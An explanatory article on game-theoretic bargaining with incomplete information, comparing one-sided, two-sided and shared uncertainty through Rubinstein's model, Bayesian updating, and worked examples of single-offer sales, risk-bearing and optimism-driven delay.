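# Bargaining when the other side's preferences are unknown: one-sided, two-sided and shared uncertainty

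## What each side knows, and how a bargain is modelled

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about two parties who can both gain from an agreement but want different terms. In the standard example, a seller owns something that is worth nothing to her if she keeps it, and a buyer would pay up to some limit for it. Any price between zero and that limit leaves both better off than no sale. The gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the two divide these gains.

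A seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to 150 can compare any price she might ask with that limit. Suppose she knows only that his limit is either 100 or 150. If she asks 140, she may lose a sale that she would have made at 95, but if she asks 95, she may get less than he would have paid. A buyer whose limit is 150 also has a reason to haggle as if it were 100, and the seller, who can work this out, cannot conclude from a refusal that his limit is 100. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) add in their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, that a bargainer who really is in a strong position may not be believed unless he does something that a weak bargainer would not find worth imitating.

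### The benchmark: both sides know everything

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides the usual model of bargaining with complete information, which is needed as a comparison to see what missing information does. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and they keep taking turns with no fixed end. Earlier offers don't bind them, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

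The players have a reason to agree early because delay reduces what they can expect to get. In the simplest version, a share that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can also represent risk. If the players do not mind waiting but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks collapse for good, Binmore and colleagues replace δ with 1 − p and reach essentially the same conclusion.

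Rubinstein also had to rule out empty threats. Suppose the seller declares that she will never take less than 0.8 of the pie. If the buyer believes her, he can do no better than settle for 0.2. Their strategies are then best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The same is true for any other share she might have named, so Nash equilibrium does not predict how they will split the pie. Subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires each strategy to be optimal after every possible sequence of offers, including sequences that should never occur. The seller's threat does not meet this requirement, because with δ = 0.9, getting 0.8 next round is worth 0.72 today, so she should accept an offer of 0.75 despite her declaration.

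The solution follows from two indifference conditions. Let x be the share the seller keeps when she proposes, and y the share she receives when the buyer proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side could get by waiting, so each offer leaves the other side just indifferent between accepting it and refusing in order to make the next proposal:

- 1 − x = δ(1 − y), for the buyer facing the seller's offer;
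- y = δx, for the seller facing the buyer's offer.

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ − δ²x, so x(1 − δ²) = 1 − δ, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 0.526 and the buyer gets 0.474. If the buyer refused, he could keep 0.526 one round later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 today, so he gains nothing by refusing.

In the lecture overheads *Bargaining*, Rasmusen (1999) reaches the same number from a game with a last round. Whoever makes the final offer keeps everything. One round earlier, the other player has to concede 0.9 to him, and one round before that he can keep 0.91. Further back, his share when he proposes falls towards 0.53. The endless game has no last round to start from, so the neatest proof, by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, uses a different method. Let M be the most that the first proposer could get in any equilibrium.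 The reasoning above gives M = 1 − δ(1 − δM). The least she could get satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the most and the least are equal.

The two sides agree in the first round. Delay would waste part of the pie, and the proposer knows exactly what the other side could get by waiting, so she can offer that much at once and keep what the delay would have destroyed. She can work out this offer only because she knows the other side's preferences, so private information undermines this step.

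If the players differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is her own discount factor and δ₂ the responder's. A player's share always rises with her own patience. The advantage of going first fades as the rounds get shorter. With a common δ of 0.99, the split is 0.5025 to 0.4975.

Even with full knowledge, players may not agree quickly in some versions of the game. Binmore and colleagues consider a game in which each round of delay costs each player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the share. The first proposer gets the whole pie if her cost is lower than the other player's, but only an amount equal to the other player's cost if hers is higher. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and some involve refused offers and delay when the common cost is no more than a third of the pie. In the discounting game, any division can be an equilibrium if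 the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99.

### Types, and a lottery that both sides understand

When players do not know each other's preferences, their reasoning about each other can continue without end. The seller's offer depends on what she believes about the buyer's limit, what she thinks he believes about her cost, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his limit, and so on. John Harsanyi worked on this problem from the 1950s, including in an early paper, *Bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function* (1962). Economists still use the solution he presented in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967).

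Harsanyi replaced the original situation with a game that begins with a lottery. The lottery gives each player a type, a private characteristic that the other side may not know, such as a valuation, a cost of delay or a degree of stubbornness. Each player sees only their own type, but both know the odds. A type can also include what a player has learned about the opponent. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price after four chance events. Two of these determine the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Both players know all the rules of the new game but do not see the full result of the lottery, just as a card player does not see the other hands. Game theory already had methods for analysing such games.

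An equilibrium of such a game has to specify what every possible type would do, including types that are not present. A seller facing a buyer whose limit is 150 does not know that limit, so to interpret his refusal she has to consider what a buyer with a limit of 100 would have done. In a version of the model that Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi, each type is a separate player who chooses a strategy in advance, and the lottery then picks which of them will play.

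The device works only if the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that one probability distribution could have produced all of them. It does not cover two people who have the same evidence but disagree about the odds, and Harsanyi had to treat such cases separately. Bargaining theorists have mostly accepted this restriction and built their models on his lottery.

### What a refusal reveals

Subgame perfection, which is used to solve Rubinstein's game, is of little use here. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that it applies to parts of a game that one can analyse on their own. When types are private, one can't analyse a later round this way without specifying what the players believe at that point. An equilibrium therefore has to include beliefs as well as strategies. A bargainer's prior belief is the set of probabilities they assign to the other's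 types at the start, and their posterior belief is the updated set after an offer or a refusal.

Take a buyer whose limit is 100 or 150, as in one of Rasmusen's examples, and suppose the seller thinks the two equally likely. She asks 120. A buyer with the low limit refuses. Suppose a buyer with the high limit would accept with probability 0.8. Then of every 100 buyers she might meet, 50 have the low limit and refuse, and 10 have the high limit and refuse anyway. After a refusal she should put the probability of the low limit at 50/60, or about 0.83, up from 0.5. This is Bayes' rule:

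P(low | refusal) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If every high-limit buyer had accepted, she would have known from the refusal that the limit was low. Game theorists call this separating, because the types act differently. The types would be pooling if high-limit buyers had all refused too, and her probability would have stayed at 0.5.

The figure of 0.8 was assumed in this example, but in a full model it must be derived. How willing a high-limit buyer is to pay 120 depends on the price he expects next. That price depends on what the seller believes after a refusal, and her belief depends on how often high-limit buyers accept. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Every strategy is optimal after every history, given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Fudenberg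 and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, used this concept to solve a two-period bargaining game.

Bayes' rule cannot be applied after an event that has probability zero in equilibrium. If the seller asks 90 and both types are certain to accept in equilibrium, a refusal has probability zero, and the rule would require her to divide zero by zero. The basic definition lets her believe anything after such a refusal. Many authors add conditions, for instance that a seller who asks an unexpected price learns nothing about the buyer from her own behaviour. Manea finds no single clear definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the literature and prefers the stricter sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Kreps and Wilson imagine that the players make every possible mistake with some small probability, so that Bayes' rule always gives an answer.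 The admissible beliefs are the limits of these answers as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, point out that under sequential equilibrium, too, Bayes' rule determines beliefs as long as everyone follows the equilibrium. It does not settle what players should believe after an unexpected move. These beliefs matter a great deal in bargaining, because a player decides whether to make an unexpected offer by considering how the other side would interpret it. Binmore and colleagues thought in 1989 that game theory had no firmly grounded principles for choosing among the possible interpretations.

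Who makes the offers also matters. When the uninformed side makes them, it can learn about the other side by screening, which means proposing terms that some types accept and others refuse. An informed side can signal its type through its own offers or how long it holds out, if another type would lose more than it gained by copying that behaviour.

### Who knows what

The lottery makes it easy to compare one information structure with another, because the draw can stay the same while the people who see it change. Rasmusen sets up a sale in this way. Chance picks the seller's value and the buyer's value, each evenly spread between 0 and 1. In one game both players see both numbers, and in another each player sees only his or her own. Four structures cover most of the theory:

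| Structure | Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Whose behaviour can reveal something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known preferences | both know it | both know it | nobody's |
| One-sided private information | both know it | only the buyer knows it | the buyer's |
| Two-sided private information | only the seller knows it | only the buyer knows it | both players' |
| Shared ignorance | both know it | neither knows it, and both hold the same beliefs | nobody's |

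The one-sided case can also run the other way, with the seller holding the secret. Both versions are called asymmetric uncertainty. Writers use "symmetric uncertainty" in two senses. It can mean two-sided private information in which the positions mirror each other, so that each bargainer has a secret and is guessing at the other's. It can also mean shared ignorance, in which nobody has a secret. The two senses differ in what offers and refusals can reveal. Suppose a plot of land may have oil under it and neither party has drilled. If the buyer refuses a price of 120, the seller learns nothing about the oil, because he knows no more about it than she does. He cannot bluff about it either. If each side had a private survey, every offer and refusal might reveal something about what the surveys found.

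Harsanyi's paper separates the quantities that no player knows from those that at least one player knows. Harsanyi removes the first kind before the game begins by replacing each player's payoff with its expected value. What an individual player knows stays in the model as part of that player's type. Suppose neither side knows whether the land is worth 100 or 150 to the buyer, and both values are equally likely. If the buyer cares only about the average, the two sides can bargain as though both knew the land to be worth 125 to him. This shortcut assumes that neither side learns anything before the deal closes. A seller can never use it when the buyer alone knows the value, because a buyer who knows that the land is worth 150 to him will not behave like one for whom it is worth 125.

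Shared uncertainty can still do harm when both players average over the possibilities. Binmore and colleagues describe a game that John Nash studied in 1953, in which two players make simultaneous demands without knowing exactly how much there is to divide. Both assign the same probability to their demands being compatible. A larger demand makes it more likely that both get nothing, so each player has to weigh that risk even though neither has private information.

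### Secrets about value and secrets about delay

It matters what the private information is about, as well as who holds it. When valuations are private, the two sides may not know whether a trade could benefit both. If the seller's cost might be 110 and the buyer's limit might be 100, a breakdown may be a failed bluff, or it may be the right outcome because no price would suit both. Theorists therefore ask whether there is a gap, meaning that both sides know the gains from trade exceed some positive minimum. There is a gap when the seller's cost is known to be zero and the buyer's limit is either 100 or 150, so any failure to trade is wasteful.

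When the secret is a player's cost of delay, both sides know the size of the pie and that agreement is worth having, but one doesn't know how long the other can hold out. The benchmark formulas show that this can greatly affect the split. A first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.53 of the pie against an equally patient opponent and 0.91 against one whose discount factor is 0.5. The difference is even larger with fixed costs. If waiting a round costs the first proposer 0.05, she gets the whole pie against an opponent whose cost is 0.10 and only 0.02 against one whose cost is 0.02. Rubinstein published a model in 1985 in which this kind of cost is the secret.

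The two kinds of secret overlap when players discount the future, because a buyer who hides a high valuation also hides that he has more to lose by waiting. Suppose he can buy the good for 100 either today or next round, with δ = 0.9. If the most he would pay is 150, waiting reduces his gain from 50 to 45. If the most he would pay is 100, he gains nothing in either round, so he loses nothing by waiting.

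## A single take-it-or-leave-it offer under each kind of uncertainty

In the simplest bargaining procedure the seller names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses it, and the talks end either way. After a refusal she keeps the good and he keeps his money. Since no better price can follow, he has nothing to gain by bluffing and should accept any price below what he expects the good to be worth to him. (People in experiments sometimes turn such prices down, but the theory leaves spite and pride out.)

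Suppose the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value, v, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sale creates a gain of v, so the gains from trade average 1/2 if the good is always sold.

When both sides know v, the seller asks for v, or slightly less, and the buyer accepts. The seller gets the whole gain, which averages 1/2.

When neither side knows v, a risk-neutral buyer values the good at its average, 1/2 (a risk-averse buyer would want a discount). The seller asks 1/2 and he accepts every time. The good may turn out to be worth 0.1 or 0.9 to him, but the gains from trade still average 1/2 and the seller still gets all of them. In *Lemonade from lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2025) find the same equality in a more general model. As long as the good is never worth more to the seller than to the buyer, she does equally well whether both sides know everything or neither side knows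 anything.

The outcome depends on how the buyer interprets an unexpected price. Under the loosest definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the equilibrium price could be 0.1, because the buyer would take any other price as proof that the good was worthless to him. Kartik and Zhong rule this out by requiring that the buyer learn nothing about v from a price set by a seller who knows no more than he does.

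### Price against the chance of a sale

Now suppose only the buyer knows v. He accepts a price p if v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected profit is p(1 − p). She sells 60 per cent of the time at a price of 0.4 and 40 per cent of the time at 0.6, making 0.24 on average in both cases. The best price is 1/2, which earns her 1/4 on average.

She therefore asks the same price as when neither side knew v, but now sells only half the time. Buyers with values above 1/2 keep the difference between v and 1/2, which comes to 1/8 averaged over all buyers, including those who refuse. The total gain is 3/8, or 75 per cent of what was possible. The seller earns 1/4 less than under shared ignorance. Half of that loss goes to the buyer, and the other half is lost to both sides because some sales no longer happen.

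Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, show that this is the ordinary problem of a monopolist who sets one price for many customers. The chance of a sale, q, plays the part of the quantity sold. To sell with probability q, the seller has to ask 1 − q, so her revenue is q(1 − q) and her marginal revenue, the extra revenue from a slightly higher chance of selling, is 1 − 2q. A seller who wants to include buyers with values down to v has to sell with probability 1 − v, so the marginal revenue from including a buyer of value v is 2v − 1. For other distributions the formula is

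MR(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that the buyer's value is below v and f(v) is the density of values at v. The subtracted term is the cost of reaching this buyer: to win him, she has to lower the price for everyone who would have paid more.

A seller should sell to every buyer whose marginal revenue is at least her cost. With a cost of zero, that means 2v − 1 ≥ 0, or v ≥ 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would pay more than the good costs her, but his marginal revenue is −0.2, so she prefers not to sell to him.

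The seller can hold to this price only because the rules forbid a second offer. After a refusal, she knows that v is below 1/2 and would ask 1/4 if she could name another price.

### When the buyer makes the offer

Suppose the informed buyer names the price instead. He knows that the seller's cost is zero and that she will accept anything above it, so he offers 0, or slightly more, whatever his value is. Trade is certain, the gains are back to 1/2, and he gets all of them. His private information doesn't reduce the gains because the seller doesn't need to know v to decide whether to accept.

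In this example, one-sided private information is wasteful only if the uninformed side sets the price. The same is true when only the seller knows his cost and both sides know the buyer's value. A buyer who sets the price will sometimes offer too little, while a seller who sets it will ask for exactly what the good is worth to the buyer.

Neither side would choose a compromise price, but one would reduce the total gain only slightly. In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) work out the same example with the price fixed at 0.2. On average the seller gains 0.16 and the buyer 0.32, for a total of 0.48, which is 96 per cent of the maximum possible. Each gets 64 per cent of what they could have gained by setting the price themselves.

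Much of the theory has the uninformed side make all the offers, even though letting the informed side propose works so well. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture slides *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, explains that games in which informed players signal through their offers have many equilibria. This problem does not arise in the example above, because the seller knows what the good is worth to her and has no later decision to make.

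### When the seller has a secret too

Now let chance also pick the seller's cost, s, evenly from 0 to 1 and independently of v, and let only the seller see it. If she asks p, her expected profit is (p − s)(1 − p). Setting marginal revenue equal to cost gives 2p − 1 = s, so her best price is

p = (1 + s)/2.

A seller whose cost is 0.6 asks 0.8 and makes a sale one time in five.

For a given cost s, the seller's average gain is (1 − s)²/4 and the buyer's is (1 − s)²/8, out of a possible (1 − s)²/2. The average of (1 − s)² over all costs is 1/3, so the seller gets 1/12 and the buyer gets 1/24, for a total of 1/8. The most they could have gained together is 1/6, because the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in half of all cases, by 1/3 on average in those cases (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*). The two sides again realise 75 per cent of the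 possible gains. Other procedures can do better, but *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) puts the limit for any procedure at 84 per cent.

Keeping the seller's cost, s, private as well does not reduce the gains from trade any further. If the buyer could see s, the seller would still ask (1 + s)/2, the buyer would still accept when v was at least that high, and the gains would still be 1/8. He only has to compare the price with his own value, so her profit doesn't affect his decision. He can even work out from a price of 0.8 that her cost is 0.6, but he has no use for the information.

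A more elaborate scheme than a single price would not earn her more either. *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Private Information* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2008) shows that a seller who faces one buyer and may propose any procedure, including a fixed price, earns the same expected profit as if her cost were public. She can't earn less, because she can always offer her best fixed price, and the buyer's response to that price doesn't depend on what he believes about her. Averaged over all her possible costs, these fixed prices also yield as much profit as any procedure could. A seller with one cost could therefore earn more only if a seller with another cost earned less, but that other seller could offer her own best fixed price instead.

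If the buyer makes the offer in this two-sided case, he offers v/2, and the seller accepts if her cost is no higher than that. The total is again 1/8, but now he gets 1/12 and she gets 1/24. Changing the proposer no longer removes the waste, because either proposer has to guess the other side's limit.

The proposer's private information starts to matter when the other side can use what they infer from the offer. If there were a second round, a buyer who had inferred from a price of 0.8 that the seller's cost was 0.6 would know how far she could lower her price, so she would have to consider that before asking 0.8. The private information also matters when both sides name prices at the same time, because the buyer's best bid then depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he believes about her cost.

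### When the seller knows something about the buyer's value

The argument also fails if the seller knows something about the good's quality that the buyer doesn't. For example, a used car's owner knows how reliable it is, and its reliability affects what it is worth to both the owner and the buyer. Economists call such values interdependent. They call values private when each side's own information determines what the good is worth to it.

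In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, the seller's value, s, is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the car is worth βs to the buyer, with β above 1. Both sides know that they could gain from a sale. Suppose β is 1.5 and the going price is 0.8. Every owner with s up to 0.8 would sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.4 to its owner and 0.6 to the buyer, which is less than the price. Any other price has the same problem. If β is below 2, no procedure that both sides would willingly join produces any trade.

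Less extreme cases leave room for some trade, but the price then also signals quality. Shneyerov and Xu (2013) find that sellers making a single offer of this kind ask more than they would if they had to disclose what they know. Nishimura (2019), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, identifies two reasons why too few sales take place. The seller gives up some sales to get more from eager buyers, as any monopolist does, and gives up others to deter a seller with a worse good from imitating her. The game can have many equilibria, but only the one worst for the seller passes a standard test of whether the buyer's beliefs are reasonable.

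The seller can even do worse by knowing more than the buyer about what the good is worth to him. In one of Kartik and Zhong's cases, the buyer knows nothing about his value and the seller learns only whether it is the lowest possible. Suppose the lowest value and her cost are both zero. In one equilibrium she sets a price of zero, because he would take any higher price as a sign that the good was worthless to him. He gets the entire gain from trade, although she names the price.

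Mylovanov and Tröger give an example in which a secret helps the seller. A buyer has 2 units of money and values each unit of a good at 1. The seller has either 1 unit or 3, with equal probability, and has no use for the good herself. If the buyer could see her stock, he would pay 1 for the single unit or 2, all his money, for the three, so she would make 1.5 on average. If he can't see it, she can offer whatever she has for 2. He expects to receive 2 units on average, so he accepts, and she makes 2 every time.

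### When shared ignorance is worse

When the cost was zero, every sale was worth making, so the buyer's ignorance of his value did no harm. If both sides instead know that the cost is 1/2, a sale loses value whenever v is below 1/2, and avoiding such sales requires at least one side to know v. If both know v, they trade only when it is above 1/2, and the gains average 1/8.

If neither side knows v, the good is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average, which equals the seller's cost, so the expected gain from trade is zero.

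If only the buyer knows v, the seller asks (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 and sells a quarter of the time. On average she gains 1/16 and he gains 1/32, for a total of 3/32. Her price is too high, as before, but the buyer at least refuses when the good is worth less to him than it costs her.

The buyer and seller can realise the full 1/8 even if both learn only whether v is above 1/2. If it is, the good is worth 3/4 to the buyer on average, so the seller asks 3/4 and the buyer accepts. Otherwise they don't trade. Kartik and Zhong show that, in general, publicly announcing whether a trade is worthwhile is enough to realise all the gains, and that the seller can then get all of them.

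For a known cost s below 1/2, the expected gains from trade are 1/2 − s if neither side knows v and 3(1 − s)²/8 if the buyer knows it. The two are equal when s is 1/3. When s is lower, the gains are larger if neither side knows v, because the main danger is that the seller will ask too much. When s is higher, they are larger if the buyer knows v, because the main danger is a sale when v is less than s. If s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and both sides can see it, the two effects cancel out, and the gains average 1/8 in both cases.

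In the table, the seller names the price unless the entry says otherwise, and the gains are averages over all draws.

| Seller's cost | Who knows v | Price | Chance of sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | v | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 0 | neither | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 0 | buyer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 75% |
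| 0 | buyer | 0, offered by the buyer | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 0 to 1, both know it | both | v, if above s | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 100% |
| 0 to 1, both know it | neither | 1/2, if s is below 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 75% |
| 0 to 1, both know it | buyer | (1 + s)/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 75% |
| 0 to 1, only the seller knows it | buyer | (1 + s)/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 75% |
| 0 to 1, only the seller knows it | buyer | v/2, offered by the buyer | 1/4 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 75% |
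| 1/2 | both | v, if above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 100% |
| 1/2 | neither | 1/2 | trade or not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | buyer | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 3/32 | 75% |

### Other distributions

The figure of 75 per cent comes up so often because the values are evenly spread. With other distributions, the buyer's private information may cause no loss or a very large one. Suppose a seller has no costs and the buyer's limit is either 100 or 150. If the two limits are equally likely, asking 100 earns her 100 for certain and asking 150 earns her 75 on average, so she asks 100 and always sells. She asks 150 only if the probability of the high limit is above two thirds. At 80 per cent, asking 150 earns her 120 on average, but one buyer in five refuses.

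At the other extreme, Babaioff and colleagues describe a distribution in which the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 up to some maximum. Every price in that range earns the seller 1 on average. If the maximum is 1,000, the buyer's average value is about 7.9. A price of 1 realises all of that value on average, while a price of 1,000 realises only 1, or about 13 per cent. The seller is indifferent between the two prices, so a slightly higher chance of the top value would make her ask 1,000. Raising the maximum can make the share realised at the top price arbitrarily small.

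A sale can also fail when both sides know that the gains from trade exceed some positive minimum. Suppose the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's value is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5. Ausubel and colleagues point out that a single price can be fully efficient when both sides know that a sale is worthwhile, and here a price of 0.5 would always lead to a sale. But a seller who chooses her own price asks 0.75, because that earns her the most on average, about 0.56, and a quarter of the time there is no sale.

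## When neither side knows the stakes, and when one side learns part of them

With a single offer and a good that was always worth selling, the seller earned the same on average whether both sides knew the buyer's value or neither did. This is also true when the two sides can keep making offers.

Take a plot of land that is worth nothing to the seller and either 100 or 150 to the buyer, with equal probability. Neither will find out which until after the sale. They take turns to make offers, as in Rubinstein's game, with a discount factor of 0.9, and both care only about averages. Let P be the price the seller asks on her turn and Q the price the buyer offers on his. Each offer leaves the other side just willing to accept:

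- 125 − P = 0.9(125 − Q), for the buyer facing the seller's price;
- Q = 0.9P, for the seller facing the buyer's price.

This gives P = 125/1.9, or about 65.8, and the buyer accepts it in the first round. If both had known the value, the price would have been 52.6 for the poorer plot and 78.9 for the better one, which also averages 65.8. But now the buyer bears all the risk, and ends up with 34.2 if the plot is the poorer one or 84.2 if it is the better one.

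The complete-information solution still applies because a refusal reveals nothing, so both sides keep valuing the land at its average of 125. Even without private information, the outcome can change if either side dislikes risk, if news arrives during the talks, or if they disagree about the odds.

### When one side bears the risk

A risk-averse buyer of the land would want some compensation for the gamble. White (2006), in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that risk typically raises what a risk-averse player receives on average, and can even leave him better off than a certain payoff would.

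The effect is easiest to see in the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two players' expected utilities when failure to agree gives each a utility of zero. Alternating offers lead to nearly the same division when the rounds are short. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) applies White's theory to pies such as one that is equally likely to be worth 12 or 28 euros. One player gets a fixed payment, y, and the other gets whatever is left.

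Suppose each player's utility is the square root of the money received. They would split a certain pie of 20 equally. With the risky pie, the payment has to maximise

√y × ½(√(12 − y) + √(28 − y)),

which gives y = 8.4. The player who bears the risk ends up with 3.6 or 19.6, an average of 11.6. To him this gamble is worth exactly as much as a certain 10, so the whole cost of the risk has fallen on the other player.

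The player who bears the risk can do better still if the other player is risk-neutral. With a certain pie, he would get only 6.7 and the other player 13.3, because risk aversion weakens a bargainer. With the risky pie, the other player's fixed payment falls to 10.4. The uncertain remainder is worth as much to the risk-bearer as a certain 7.4, so he would rather bargain over the risky pie.

White explains this by prudence, the trait that makes people save more when their future income is uncertain. For a prudent person, the benefit of an extra euro rises steeply as he gets poorer. Risk therefore increases the average benefit of an extra euro, which makes him more willing to hold out for it, as if he had become more patient. In the Nash version, a small risk raises his average receipts if

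−u‴/u″ > −u′/u,

where u is his utility from his share and the dashes mark its successive derivatives. The left side measures prudence and the right side is negative, so every prudent player meets the condition. Being better off overall is harder. If both players have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that they judge a gamble by its size relative to what they have, a small risk benefits the player who bears it only if he would have received less than half of a certain pie.

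In a laboratory experiment, Embrey and colleagues gave pairs of students four minutes to agree on the fixed payment. Payments fell as the pies became riskier, as the theory predicts. However, the less risk-averse players gained most from bearing risk, which the theory does not predict. About 20 per cent of the negotiations over the riskiest pie failed, compared with 4 per cent for the certain pie. This was not quite a game of shared ignorance, because the students did not know each other's attitudes to risk, and a player who hardly minded risk could therefore collect compensation meant for a more risk-averse one.

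### When waiting may enlarge the pie

In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, Merlo and Wilson (1995) let the size of the pie and the order of offers change at random from round to round. All players see the current state and know the probabilities of future states.

Suppose the pie is worth 1 today. Next round it will be worth 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and will then stay at that size. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 to the two players together. The other player will reject any offer worth less than he expects from waiting, and today's proposer will want to keep at least as much as she expects from it. Together they would need 1.125, which is more than today's pie, so they wait. They may end up dividing only 0.5, but on average the delay makes both better off.

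In the usual version, the players have the same discount factor and care only about their average receipts. Merlo and Tang (2011), in *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models*, write the total value of the negotiation as

V = max{c, δE[V′]},

where c is the current size of the pie and E[V′] is the expected total value one round later. The players agree as soon as c is at least δE[V′]. The formula does not contain the proposer's identity, which affects the division but not the date of the agreement. The players settle when a single owner of the whole pie would choose to consume it. Merlo and Tang's example is a group of investors deciding when to sell a portfolio that they own jointly. The equilibrium is efficient, as Merlo and Wilson (1997), in *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining*, also found.

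The same rule covers news about a value that never changes. Suppose a good costs the seller s, its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides will learn that value before the next round. Trading now gives them an average joint gain of 1/2 − s. Waiting lets them cancel the sale if the value turns out to be below the cost, and is worth 0.9(1 − s)²/2. At a cost of 0.1, they gain 0.40 by trading now and 0.36 by waiting, so they trade. At a cost of 0.4, the figures are 0.10 and 0.16, so they wait. The switch from trading to waiting happens at a cost of about 0.24. Since both sides may choose to wait even when they have the same information, a long negotiation doesn't prove that either side has private information.

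This efficiency depends on both sides having to consent. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* predicts that majority rule can lead larger groups to reach agreements too early, and its experiment supports that prediction.

### Optimism that both sides can see

Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, considers players who disagree about how often each will get to make the offer, and who know that they disagree. Each is optimistic about his own chances and thinks the other is mistaken. Neither has private information, but the model drops Harsanyi's requirement that beliefs be consistent.

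Suppose two players are dividing a dollar that is worth 1 today, 0.7 next round and nothing after that. Each is certain that he will make the last offer and take everything, so each wants at least 0.7 today. Their demands add up to at least 1.4, which is more than the dollar available, so they wait, and one of them turns out to be wrong. Economists since John Hicks in 1932 have used this kind of reasoning to explain why bargainers fail to settle promptly.

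Yildiz found that the delay disappears if the same game lasts for four rounds. The dollar again loses 30 per cent of its value each round, and each player is always certain that he will make all the remaining offers. If they reached the third round, they would fail to agree, for the reason just given. Both can foresee this in the second round, so they know that refusing an offer would mean waiting until the fourth, when the whole dollar would be worth only 0.49 of its second-round value. Whoever makes the second-round offer can therefore give the other player 0.49 and keep 0.51. In the first round, each player expects to get that 0.51, but a round's delay reduces its value today to about 0.36. Their claims add up to about 0.71, less than the whole dollar, so they agree at once.

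More generally, let Sₜ be the sum of what the two players expect to get if they are still bargaining in round t. Let yₜ measure their optimism: it is the sum of the probabilities that they give to making the offer in that round, minus 1. In any round in which they would agree,

Sₜ = 1 + yₜ(1 − δSₜ₊₁).

The term in brackets is what a player gains by making the offer. If both players expect to do well in later rounds, Sₜ₊₁ is large and this gain is small, so even extreme optimism about making the offer adds little to their demands. Yildiz proves that the players agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough and their forecasts do not depend on who made the earlier offers. Optimism can still cause a delay close to a deadline, but with δ = 0.9 it lasts at most six rounds.

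Differing forecasts can delay agreement. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz lets the players learn as they bargain. Each expects events to prove him right and persuade the other side, so they hold out until a date that both could have worked out at the start. They may also wait if they are optimistic about deals with other people, since they can take those without each other's consent. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz shows that when players disagree about the value of the assets they are dividing, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if they can write sufficiently flexible contracts.

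If a player can hide their optimism, it becomes an ordinary type, like any other private information. In another of Yildiz's examples, the first player will make every offer. She is fairly sure that the second player knows this, but there is a small chance that he wrongly expects to make the next offer himself. With δ = 0.9, she offers him nothing if she puts that chance below 9 per cent. If he is optimistic, he refuses, and agreement is again delayed.

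### A buyer who learns part of his value

Shared ignorance and full private knowledge are the two ends of a range. Suppose again that a seller names a single price for a good that costs her nothing and whose value to the buyer, v, is evenly spread between 0 and 1. She asks 1/2 both when the buyer knows nothing about v and when he knows it exactly. When he learns only something about v, her price depends on what he learns.

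Suppose the buyer privately learns only whether v is above 1/2. The seller knows that he will learn this, but she doesn't learn the answer herself. On average, the good is worth 1/4 to him if v is below 1/2 and 3/4 if it is above. She can earn 0.25 by asking 1/4 and always selling, or 0.375 by asking 3/4 and selling half the time, so she asks 3/4. The buyer gains nothing from his information, and half the sales are lost.

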